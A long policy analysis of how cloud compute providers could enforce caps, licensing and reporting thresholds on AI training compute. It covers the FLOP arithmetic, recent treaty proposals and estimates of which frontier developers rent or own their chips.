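# Cloud compute providers as enforcers of limits on AI training

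## What a cloud provider would have to do to enforce a training limit

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Regulators use it as a rough proxy for how capable and how dangerous a model might be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that developers can calculate compute before training, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only after training, or even after release. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. Several laws, and even more proposals, set a FLOP threshold and impose duties or a ban on training runs that exceed it.

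A training limit does little unless someone notices when a run exceeds it, and a ban also requires someone who can stop the run. Companies that rent out AI chips might do both. A compute provider is any company that gives others, or its own AI division, access to such chips at scale.

### How developers get hold of enough chips

A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training software runs a batch of data through the model, calculates how each weight should change to make the output less wrong, applies the changes and repeats the process with another batch. Developers do this on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A single H100 would take about 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so developers divide the work among tens of thousands of them. At every step, groups of chips have to combine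 their results before any group can continue.

The network between the chips matters almost as much as the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats high-bandwidth links as essential to frontier training with current techniques, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the chips must be in the same place. Newer methods, in which chips only rarely exchange updates, weaken that assumption somewhat. Still, an ordinary frontier run occupies somebody's very large, very expensive cluster for months.

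If a developer buys its accelerators and runs them in its own data center, no supplier controls its access to them. If it leases, it takes over a building or a complete cluster inside one, usually for years, and the landlord may control little beyond the premises and the power supply. If it rents, it pays for time on machines that another company owns and operates. Cloud companies bill for on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours and for reserved ones in days to months, according to Heim and colleagues, and they can withdraw access through their own management software. Leasing and renting are harder to tell apart for the largest customers, who may reserve an entire purpose-built cluster for years.

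The form of cloud rental that matters for training is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing capacity and runs software it chooses. The provider knows which machines the customer has and for how long, but by design it does not normally inspect the customer's code or data. Someone who sends questions to a finished chatbot also uses a data center, but does not control its chips and cannot use them to train a model from scratch.

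Two kinds of company sell IaaS at this scale. Hyperscalers are the few very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are newer and mainly rent out accelerators. Some hyperscalers also build frontier models, so the same company would be both enforcer and developer.

### The arithmetic of a training limit

A provider can estimate a training run's size with one multiplication:

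**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

A training run would need roughly 29,000 H100 chips to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a 2023 US executive order, in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The H100's peak speed is about 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that speed, one chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.4 × 10^21 over 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

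Heim and colleagues give a much larger requirement for the same limit, around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the same duration and utilisation and a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s per chip, the formula gives about 38,000 chips. Their figure is consistent with a peak speed nearer 630 teraFLOP/s. Estimates like these can easily be off by half. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, and the peak speed from the manufacturer, but it has to assume or measure the utilisation. It may not know the numerical precision either. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a customer using 8-bit can do about twice the training for the same bill.

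The result is also only an upper limit on how much training the customer could have done. A customer with 29,000 H100s for 100 days could have trained one model with 10^26 FLOP, or ten with 10^25 each, or none if it used the chips to answer users' queries. A provider can therefore use the formula to clear small customers almost automatically, provided their accounts really are separate, but for large customers the result only gives grounds for a closer look.

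A provider may also be unable to see all the compute that counts toward a model's training. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes limits on AI development, counts the compute used for the original model as well as for later fine-tuning. For a model trained on a larger model's outputs, it also includes the compute used to train the larger model. This is sensible if the aim is to track capability, but a provider that hosts only the fine-tuning sees a small job, and learns of the 10^26 FLOP used to train the original model only if someone tells it.

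### Four rules that are easy to confuse

A training cap forbids runs above a stated amount of compute, so a provider would have to prevent such runs whoever the customer is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Several existing models took more than that, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 by the draft's estimate. A lower cap requires more providers to take part. By the same calculation as before, a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 H100s instead of 29,000, and far more companies can supply 290.

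A licence threshold allows large runs only if an authority approves them first. The same draft requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A rule that forbids large runs without a licence is also a cap in a broader sense, but the provider's work differs, because it needs to see a valid approval and check that the job matches it. Belfield expects that a duty to give notice could grow into this kind of rule, with regulators approving frontier runs in advance as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

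Under a reporting threshold, a training run may go ahead, but someone must tell the government. The clearest example is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will (*Article 52*). The Act calls the developer a "provider", but this duty does not fall on the cloud company. Developers can tell in advance that they will cross the threshold because they allocate compute before training begins (*Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

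The United States also had a reporting threshold, set at 10^26 operations by Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. His later Order 14409 expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but does not establish formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Export controls can instead depend on who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls, issued a rule in November 2026 on chips in foreign data centers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence when a data center gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or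 certain other countries. The rule measures that power in total processing performance, which reflects the speed of the chips. The requirement applies whether or not the customer trains a model, and companies from other countries could train a model of any size on the same machines without triggering it.

The export case also shows why the law needs to treat renting separately from buying. In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that position with the new rule.

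### Why regulators enlist private companies

Governments often require private firms to help enforce rules against the firms' own customers. Scholars of regulation call such firms regulatory intermediaries. Airlines, for example, keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding in specified cases. Banks verify their clients' identities, keep records and act to stop illicit transfers. These firms already deal with the people the state is interested in, and they control something those people need.

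Heim and colleagues make the same case for compute providers. One provider typically serves several AI developers, already collects usage data to bill them, and can identify the few that deserve attention by how much compute they use. The regulator can also compare the provider's records with what developers report about themselves. There are far fewer providers able to host frontier training than there are banks.

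A shortage of public staff is another reason to have companies do the checking. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judge that even the $450 million requested for BIS in fiscal 2027 would not close its resource gap, and they favour methods in which companies do much of the checking. The state then has to make sure that companies do it properly, which in banking it does with large penalties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks.

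### The enforcement chain

To enforce a limit on training, a provider has to identify the customer, measure the job, report it, and refuse or stop service. The four kinds of rule depend on these steps to different degrees. A reporting threshold never requires the provider to refuse service if the developer complies, while an export control depends above all on identifying the customer. A cap requires nearly all of the steps to work before the training run ends.

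Identification means finding the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, whatever name is on the contract. If this step fails, a company that one provider has cut off can return under a new name, and a developer with five accounts will be measured as five smaller developers. Document checks will catch some of this, but probably not a determined buyer, who can, as Avellar and Grunewald concede, set up or acquire a front company in a line of business that plausibly needs a lot of compute.

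Measurement can fail even when every customer gives its real name. Suppose a developer trains a model on 29,000 H100s at one provider for 25 days, saves the weights, and continues for 25 days at each of three other providers. The training uses 10^26 FLOP in total, but each provider records only a quarter of that. The developer needs no new training method, only a copy of its own files. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the computing speed available to a customer as well as the running total, since 29,000 chips are easy to notice on any single day. Avellar and Grunewald would add a platform for providers to share information, similar to those banks use against fraud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that without such a platform, each provider's records cover only its own part of the training.

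If a provider measures correctly but doesn't report the results, the government learns nothing, and other providers have no warning when the customer approaches them. Late reports are nearly as bad under a cap, because by then the model exists and the developer can copy it elsewhere. Regulators also depend on the honesty of whoever files the report. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme included setting out dummy servers with replacement serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. That case concerned physical exports, but the accused had ties to a supplier, and a cloud regime would also rely on suppliers.

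Refusing service is technically easy. Providers already revoke accounts, and Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible. But although providers were to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs under Executive Order 14110, Heim and colleagues found no explicit legal authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might be misused later. Avellar and Grunewald note that their own proposals detect violations, but somebody still has to investigate and act.

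Refusal by one provider also achieves little if another will take the customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a developer can respond by spreading its work over several providers or jurisdictions. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an argument by Alexander that highly capable open-weight models already published, whose weights anyone can download, make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. This argument applies most strongly to controls on how people use models. A limit on new training runs still has some use as long as the next generation of models needs tens of thousands of chips, though it cannot recall models that are already public.

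Chips that the developer owns are the larger gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, steering new chips into such facilities, and finding hidden ones. It lists customer checks by compute providers under the first task only. A developer that trains on its own chips doesn't need a cloud company, so a cloud company can't stop it by refusing service. For openly held capacity, Heim and colleagues would treat a company's own AI division as a customer, so that nobody could escape a rule by calling the work internal. That closes the loophole in the rules, but the company would then have to identify, measure and report on its own division and, if necessary, shut it down.

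## What proposals to halt or cap training ask of cloud providers

In 2025 three groups of researchers published plans for limiting large training runs worldwide, and all three give cloud providers some of the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips, chip sales and chip users that governments could combine to stop runs above a threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review earlier proposals and recommend a conditional treaty that lets developers train above the threshold unless public auditors judge the model too risky. Scher and colleagues go furthest, with a draft that commits a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades.

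| | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | No figure of its own; 10^25 FLOP appears as an example | AI safety institutes decide | Ban above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models); approval needed above 10^22 |
| What owners must register | Every high-performance chip, from manufacture onward; no cluster size | Sales and purchases of AI hardware; no cluster size | Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
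| Providers' duties | Identify large customers, log their use, report suspicious activity, refuse unverified users | Identify customers and report how much compute they use | Accept continuous on-site verification, which may include declaring workloads |
| Who receives reports | National or international oversight bodies | "A designated authority" | The treaty's technical body, through the state |
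| On a breach | Fines, access bans or prosecution for providers | States pause the model's development; no stated penalty for providers | States halt the run; sanctions, then disruption, against states that persist |

### Where the thresholds fall

Scholefield and colleagues found that the compute thresholds in earlier treaty proposals range ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 FLOP, proposed by Miotti and Wasil, to 10^25 FLOP, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would reach the lower threshold in about a month, so a provider enforcing it would have to monitor almost everyone who rents an accelerator. Reaching the higher threshold at the same utilisation would take roughly 2,900 H100s running for 100 days.

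Neither the pause-button paper nor the conditional treaty fixes the limit on training compute. The pause-button paper suggests that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, lowering it as models need less compute to reach a given level of performance. The treaty lets AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) set the limit and add other measures of risk. Both arrangements are flexible, but they make it unclear how many customers a provider would have to check.

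Scher and colleagues' best guesses are a limit of 10^24 FLOP for training and a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. They chose 10^24 because they don't expect models below it to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and because they want a margin for better algorithms later. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of them have publicly available weights, but a state can still forbid large modifications to them. To apply the lower limit, whoever checks a job has to know which model the customer started from and how much compute the job uses.

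### Which clusters count

The draft agreement bases registration on hardware, regardless of who uses it. It covers any cluster whose chips together exceed the computing speed or memory of 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), if the chips share a site, have fast links between them or work on the same job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify, so nearly any company that rents out accelerators at scale would have to operate from a declared site, even if no customer used more than a few chips.

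The 2023 US executive order covered clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak speed, some 6,000 times the cluster size in the draft.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly by working out what someone could do with an unregistered cluster. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A hobbyist could therefore train small models freely, while an illegal run from scratch would be impractically slow. The threshold is less effective at enforcing the limit on further training. The same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so someone could modify a powerful open-weight model beyond the legal limit without owning a cluster large enough to require registration.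 The draft forbids this, but detecting it would depend on informants or intelligence, since no inspector would be on site.

A lower threshold would narrow that gap but would be harder to enforce. According to the proposal, states could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but they might not find those with 1,000 and would likely struggle to find clusters below 100. The treaty's technical body could lower the threshold, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents. Whether developers could join many small clusters into one training run depends on the low-communication methods covered later.

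### What providers would do, and for whom

Under the pause-button plan, a customer asking for more than a set amount of compute would have to prove its identity, document its project and confirm that it complied with safety rules. The provider would check the name against sanctions lists, log all use under that identity, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone it had not verified. Regulators would inspect the provider's customer records, usage logs and system settings. These rules are fairly complete for unknown customers, but less so for a well-known AI company that passes every check and then exceeds the limit. For that case, the paper relies on limits built into the chips and on linking customer checks to a licensing system, so that only approved users get enough compute for a frontier run.

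Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that asks less of providers, who would identify their customers and report the compute each one uses "to the best of their ability". An authority could use the reports to find developers above the threshold, and AI safety institutes would examine those developers' models at intervals during training. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. The provider mainly supplies information under the treaty and is not required to cut off the customer, though a government could add that duty in its own law. The paper also reviews a proposal by Trager and others under which providers could refuse service to firms without a training licence.

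The draft by Scher and colleagues puts the obligations on states, which would have to impose them on companies. Verification at a declared site might combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. The operator might also have to declare what its chips were doing, and the technical body could rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched.

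For a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the state would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute in advance. On-site inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing and check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. This would be a large change for infrastructure as a service, where even the provider does not normally read the customer's code. A company renting chips in Virginia would have to let Chinese inspectors examine how it trains its models. The draft provides for access logs and bans inspectors from removing data, but a developer with valuable trade secrets would probably still object.

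A state that discovered a run above the thresholds would have to stop it and report it. The technical body could also pause an approved run if the model showed worrying abilities. If inspectors could not determine what chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, even without proof of a violation. This would give the provider a reason to make its data center easy to inspect.

### Why the authors don't rely on providers alone

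Customer checks and usage reports work only if providers cooperate. Scholefield and colleagues therefore add methods that don't depend on providers' cooperation: tracing hardware through customs records and financial intelligence, finding data centers with satellite and infrared imaging, energy monitoring, and inspections. They rate customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible methods and chip-based monitoring as the least, because it needs more research and might require changes to hardware already in use. Countries can already impose duties on providers, and Scholefield and colleagues recommend that they do so without waiting for a treaty.

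The pause-button paper is more hopeful about hardware. It calls for chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit, which would hold even if the operator were dishonest or the machines had no internet connection. A simpler version would license each chip for a fixed amount of computation, after which its user would have to apply for more. The paper suggests that manufacturers could add this through firmware, the chip's built-in software, within a year, although a well-resourced owner might tamper with it. A tamper-proof version would take several years. Neither version would stop a developer from dividing a large run into pieces that each stay under the limit.

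Scher and colleagues expect distrust between governments to be the difficulty. The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips, and a declaration by an American cloud company would do little to reassure the Chinese government. They also consider remote monitoring inadequate, because current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners evade it. They expect the on-chip mechanisms that could replace centralised sites to take two to five years to develop. Fitting these mechanisms to existing chips might take another one to two years, and producing new chips that contain them about four. Until the mechanisms are in place, they want inspectors present at the centralised sites.

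Their plan also covers much of the compute that developers own, which customer checks at cloud companies miss. Large private data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners, with monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. The plan describes this as acceptable because cloud customers already work that way. Declared facilities would then hold both rented and owned chips, and a cloud provider's own AI division would face the same inspections as its customers.

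*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates providers' billing and usage records as deployable today and customer checks as achievable in the near term. On-chip counting of operations still needs research. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have the feature. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to depend on provider records and human inspectors for several years.

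### Existing law

As of April 2026, none of the main rules that the same review describes is an outright cap on training compute. The EU's threshold brings extra duties, the American order required reports until it was revoked, and the United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing agreements with developers. All three approaches rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical check. Cloud providers in these jurisdictions have no general limit on training size to enforce, and a government that adopted one would first need a way to verify the figures it already receives.

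### Training that moves abroad

The main objection to a cap is that developers will train wherever it doesn't apply. Scher and colleagues agree. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These rough guesses are why they regard a purely national cap as a delay.

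The proposed response is to control where the chips go. Members of the coalition would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside it. This is plausible because few companies can make the chips. By the proposal's estimate, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Members could keep buying and using chips under supervision, which gives countries a reason to join. Countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt their projects.

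The draft agreement would let developers outside the coalition rent chips inside it, because those chips would remain under inspection wherever the customer was based. If inspection proved inadequate, members could ban such rentals. A company would therefore gain little by moving its headquarters unless it could also find enough chips in a country outside the agreement.

Scholefield and colleagues likewise think a treaty must include the United States and China to be effective. To attract other countries, they favour sharing the benefits of AI and using access to trade, citing research that found treaties more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. They borrow a scheme from Trager and others in which an international body would certify countries that met its safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest.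 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies on export controls and a global chip registry, and calls for binding rules. It notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system for coordinating export controls, does not include China. It concedes that the nuclear treaty it takes as a model did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons.

These replies are reasonably strong as long as dangerous models need thousands of scarce chips and both major powers take part. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The need for thousands of chips may not last either. They cite an estimate that the compute required to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four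 years, which 16 H100s can supply in about a week. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, including methods for spreading a run across unmonitored sites. Without an effective ban, a developer outside the coalition would eventually need neither a large data center nor a cloud provider.

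## Who rents and who owns the computers that train frontier models

The three plans in the previous section all leave some of the work to cloud providers, who can do it only for developers who train on rented chips. Among the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, while Google, Meta and xAI train mainly on chips that they or their parent companies own.

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that works from company filings, analysts' reports, power figures and satellite images. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts them to H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip with twice an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as two. Epoch measures a site's size by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, in megawatts (MW).

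### The largest developers

The usage figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover all of a developer's chip use, including research, training and answering users' queries. Most of the site figures are from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and the Alibaba entry is from Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data.

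| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Rents from | Owns | Main sites, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon; TensorWave from 2027 | Very little | Stargate Abilene, 824 MW; Stargate New Mexico, 1,750 MW planned for 2028 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | SpaceX | Google owns about 5 million | Many Google data centers |
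| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda | Very little | New Carlisle, 1,037 MW; all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | Meta owns about 2.3 million | Prometheus; Hyperion, 1,632 MW planned for 2028 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Oracle, at least until 2024 | Nearly all it uses | Colossus 2, 946 MW |
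| Alibaba | No comparable estimate | Unclear | About 213,000 Nvidia H20 chips at one site | Zhangbei, Hebei province |

OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Cloud partners own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Even at the planned site called OpenAI Stargate New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, 2026). OpenAI has also begun to rent from smaller companies. In November 2026 it agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years from TensorWave, a neocloud (ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*).

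More is known about Anthropic's suppliers because the company published a prospectus in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, the amended version shows that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* also lists up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX, up to $44.6 billion for Nscale and about $41.3 billion for Lambda. The largest site is at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025.

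Anthropic has written software that assigns its work to different chips at different providers (Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The aim is to save money and depend less on any one supplier. A regulator therefore can't see all of Anthropic's computing in any one provider's records, even though Anthropic isn't trying to hide anything.

Google owns more AI chips than any other company, roughly a quarter of the world's total. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The other half goes to Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, and to uses such as recommending content. Google also rents about 110,000 chips from SpaceX (Heffernan, in *SpaceX*), for which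 it pays about $920 million a month, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026).

Meta has no cloud division. According to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI, in mid-2025 it used roughly half of its AI compute to choose the posts and ads its users saw, and the rest for frontier models. Since late 2025 Meta has also signed large contracts to rent compute. Outside investors will share ownership of its Hyperion site in Louisiana, so even a "self-owned" data center can have several owners.

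Outsiders know much less about the Chinese developers. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has many chips, but they are H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Each has about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed, so together they equal only around 32,000 H100s. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of nearly 80,000 H100s, or about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, beyond the reach of American cloud rules. Some Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, and the US government has alleged that Moonshot AI is one of them (NDTV Profit).

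### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch figures reproduced by longform.social, Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle slightly over 1 million.

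Customers can rent only part of the four companies' share of the world's AI compute. The share falls to about 60% without Meta, and to about 48% after also excluding the half of Google's compute that doesn't go to its cloud division. Microsoft and Amazon also keep some chips for their own models and products, but neither publishes the amount. The four companies therefore rent out at most about half of the world's AI compute, and neoclouds rent out more.

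Shares of the general cloud market are a poor guide to who owns and rents out the computers that train frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of that $600 billion market, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*. Their share includes revenue from all cloud services, including storage, databases and ordinary servers that could never train a frontier model. The same three companies own about 55% of AI compute, but that includes chips they use themselves. Both figures leave out other important providers, such as SpaceX, which had no large cloud business before May 2026 but was renting hundreds of thousands of accelerators to competitors by the autumn. Some capacity could also be counted twice, because Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers.

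The five American developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest serves smaller developers, open-weight models, image generation, biology and recommendation systems, among other things. Someone other than the well-known laboratories could train a large model on this hardware, and its owners would need to watch for that.

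### How much frontier training passes through a rental

Epoch's usage figures allow a rough estimate of how much frontier training compute a developer rents at arm's length, meaning from a company that it does not control and that does not control it. A provider that owns some of the developer's shares, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic's case, can still count.

If OpenAI and Anthropic rent all their compute, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rent none, and all five use the same proportion of it for training, then about 48% of their combined training compute is rented. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used 2.9 million of the five companies' roughly 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If the errors in the table's estimates all moved the rented share in the same direction, it could be as low as 30% or as high as 64%. If the errors are independent, it probably lies between 40% and 57%.

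The estimate assumes that all five companies devote the same share of their compute to training, which is doubtful. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI devoted about half of its compute to research and development in 2025. The rented share of research and training compute would be about 57% if the other three companies devoted 40% of their compute to these uses, and about 43% if they devoted 70%. A model's final training run usually takes up only a small part of research and training compute, because most of it goes to experiments. The estimate also assumes that final runs are divided among the companies in the same way as the rest of this compute.

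The rented share probably rose during 2026. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing capacity during the year, while the world's total tripled. If the other three grew at the world rate, the rented share would reach 55%. Google's and Meta's own rentals would add a few percentage points. Including the Chinese developers and the in-house laboratories at Microsoft and Amazon would probably lower the share, since they seem to rely mostly on chips their companies own. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is about 55%, with a range of 45% to 70%.

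On these assumptions, a training cap enforced only by outside compute providers would miss between 30% and 55% of frontier training, including most of Google's. A regulator would need to deal with only a few companies to cover the rented part. OpenAI and Anthropic between them rent, or have contracts to rent, from nine companies: Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Lambda, Microsoft, Nscale, Oracle, SpaceX and TensorWave.

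### Colossus and the cost of avoiding the cloud

xAI was the only large company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the chips it used. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026 and now runs its two Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. These sites indicate what a developer needs if it wants to train without a cloud provider.

Owning the computers that train frontier models takes a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Colossus 2 site had cost about $35.8 billion by mid-2026, when it had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. An expansion due in early 2027 would bring the cost to $58 billion. But a developer could break most of the proposed limits with a much smaller site. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, the 29,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would cost about $930 million, and the 290 that could reach 10^24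 FLOP would cost about $9 million. The cost of owning chips would therefore keep most companies that wanted to exceed a high limit in the cloud, but many could afford to buy enough chips to exceed a low one.

Power was harder to arrange. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW of IT power, more than the average electricity use of San Diego. To get it quickly, xAI installed natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. The authorities have since ordered SpaceX to retire the last temporary turbines at Southaven by July 2027, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX за 18 місяців побудує стільки ж ШІ-дата-центрів, скільки Google*. So a company that owns its cluster still needs permits, even if no cloud company is involved, but those permits concern air quality and the electricity supply, and an environmental regulator has no reason to ask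 what the chips are computing.

xAI converted a former factory into Colossus 1 in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92, by the company's account (Heffernan). At Colossus 2, satellite images showed workers clearing land in late February 2025, and Epoch AI believes the first 110,000 chips were running by October. By June 2026 the site had four times as much computing capacity. Refusal by cloud providers might therefore delay a very rich developer by less than a year if it could still buy chips. This is one reason the treaty proposals control chip sales as well as cloud services.

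A site of this size is easy to see, and Epoch AI identified each stage of construction from images of the cooling equipment, turbines and roofs. By November 2026 Epoch was tracking 96 large AI sites, 76 of them in operation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Epoch's list generally includes only sites that will reach about 100 MW. A cluster of 29,000 H100-equivalents, large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, needs only about 25 MW at the efficiency of Colossus 2, so it could be left off the list. Intelligence agencies could probably still find one if they looked.

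### Making an owner report on itself

A government can order a company to report its computing capacity, and outsiders can check much of the report against the company's power and cooling equipment. SpaceX already publishes figures because it sells shares to the public. Its prospectus gave the number and type of chips in successive parts of Colossus 2, and the company reported 1.7 gigawatts across its sites at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. For June 2026, SpaceX's figures implied at least 830 MW of power for the servers at Colossus 2. Epoch AI calculated that the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the available generators about 900 MW.

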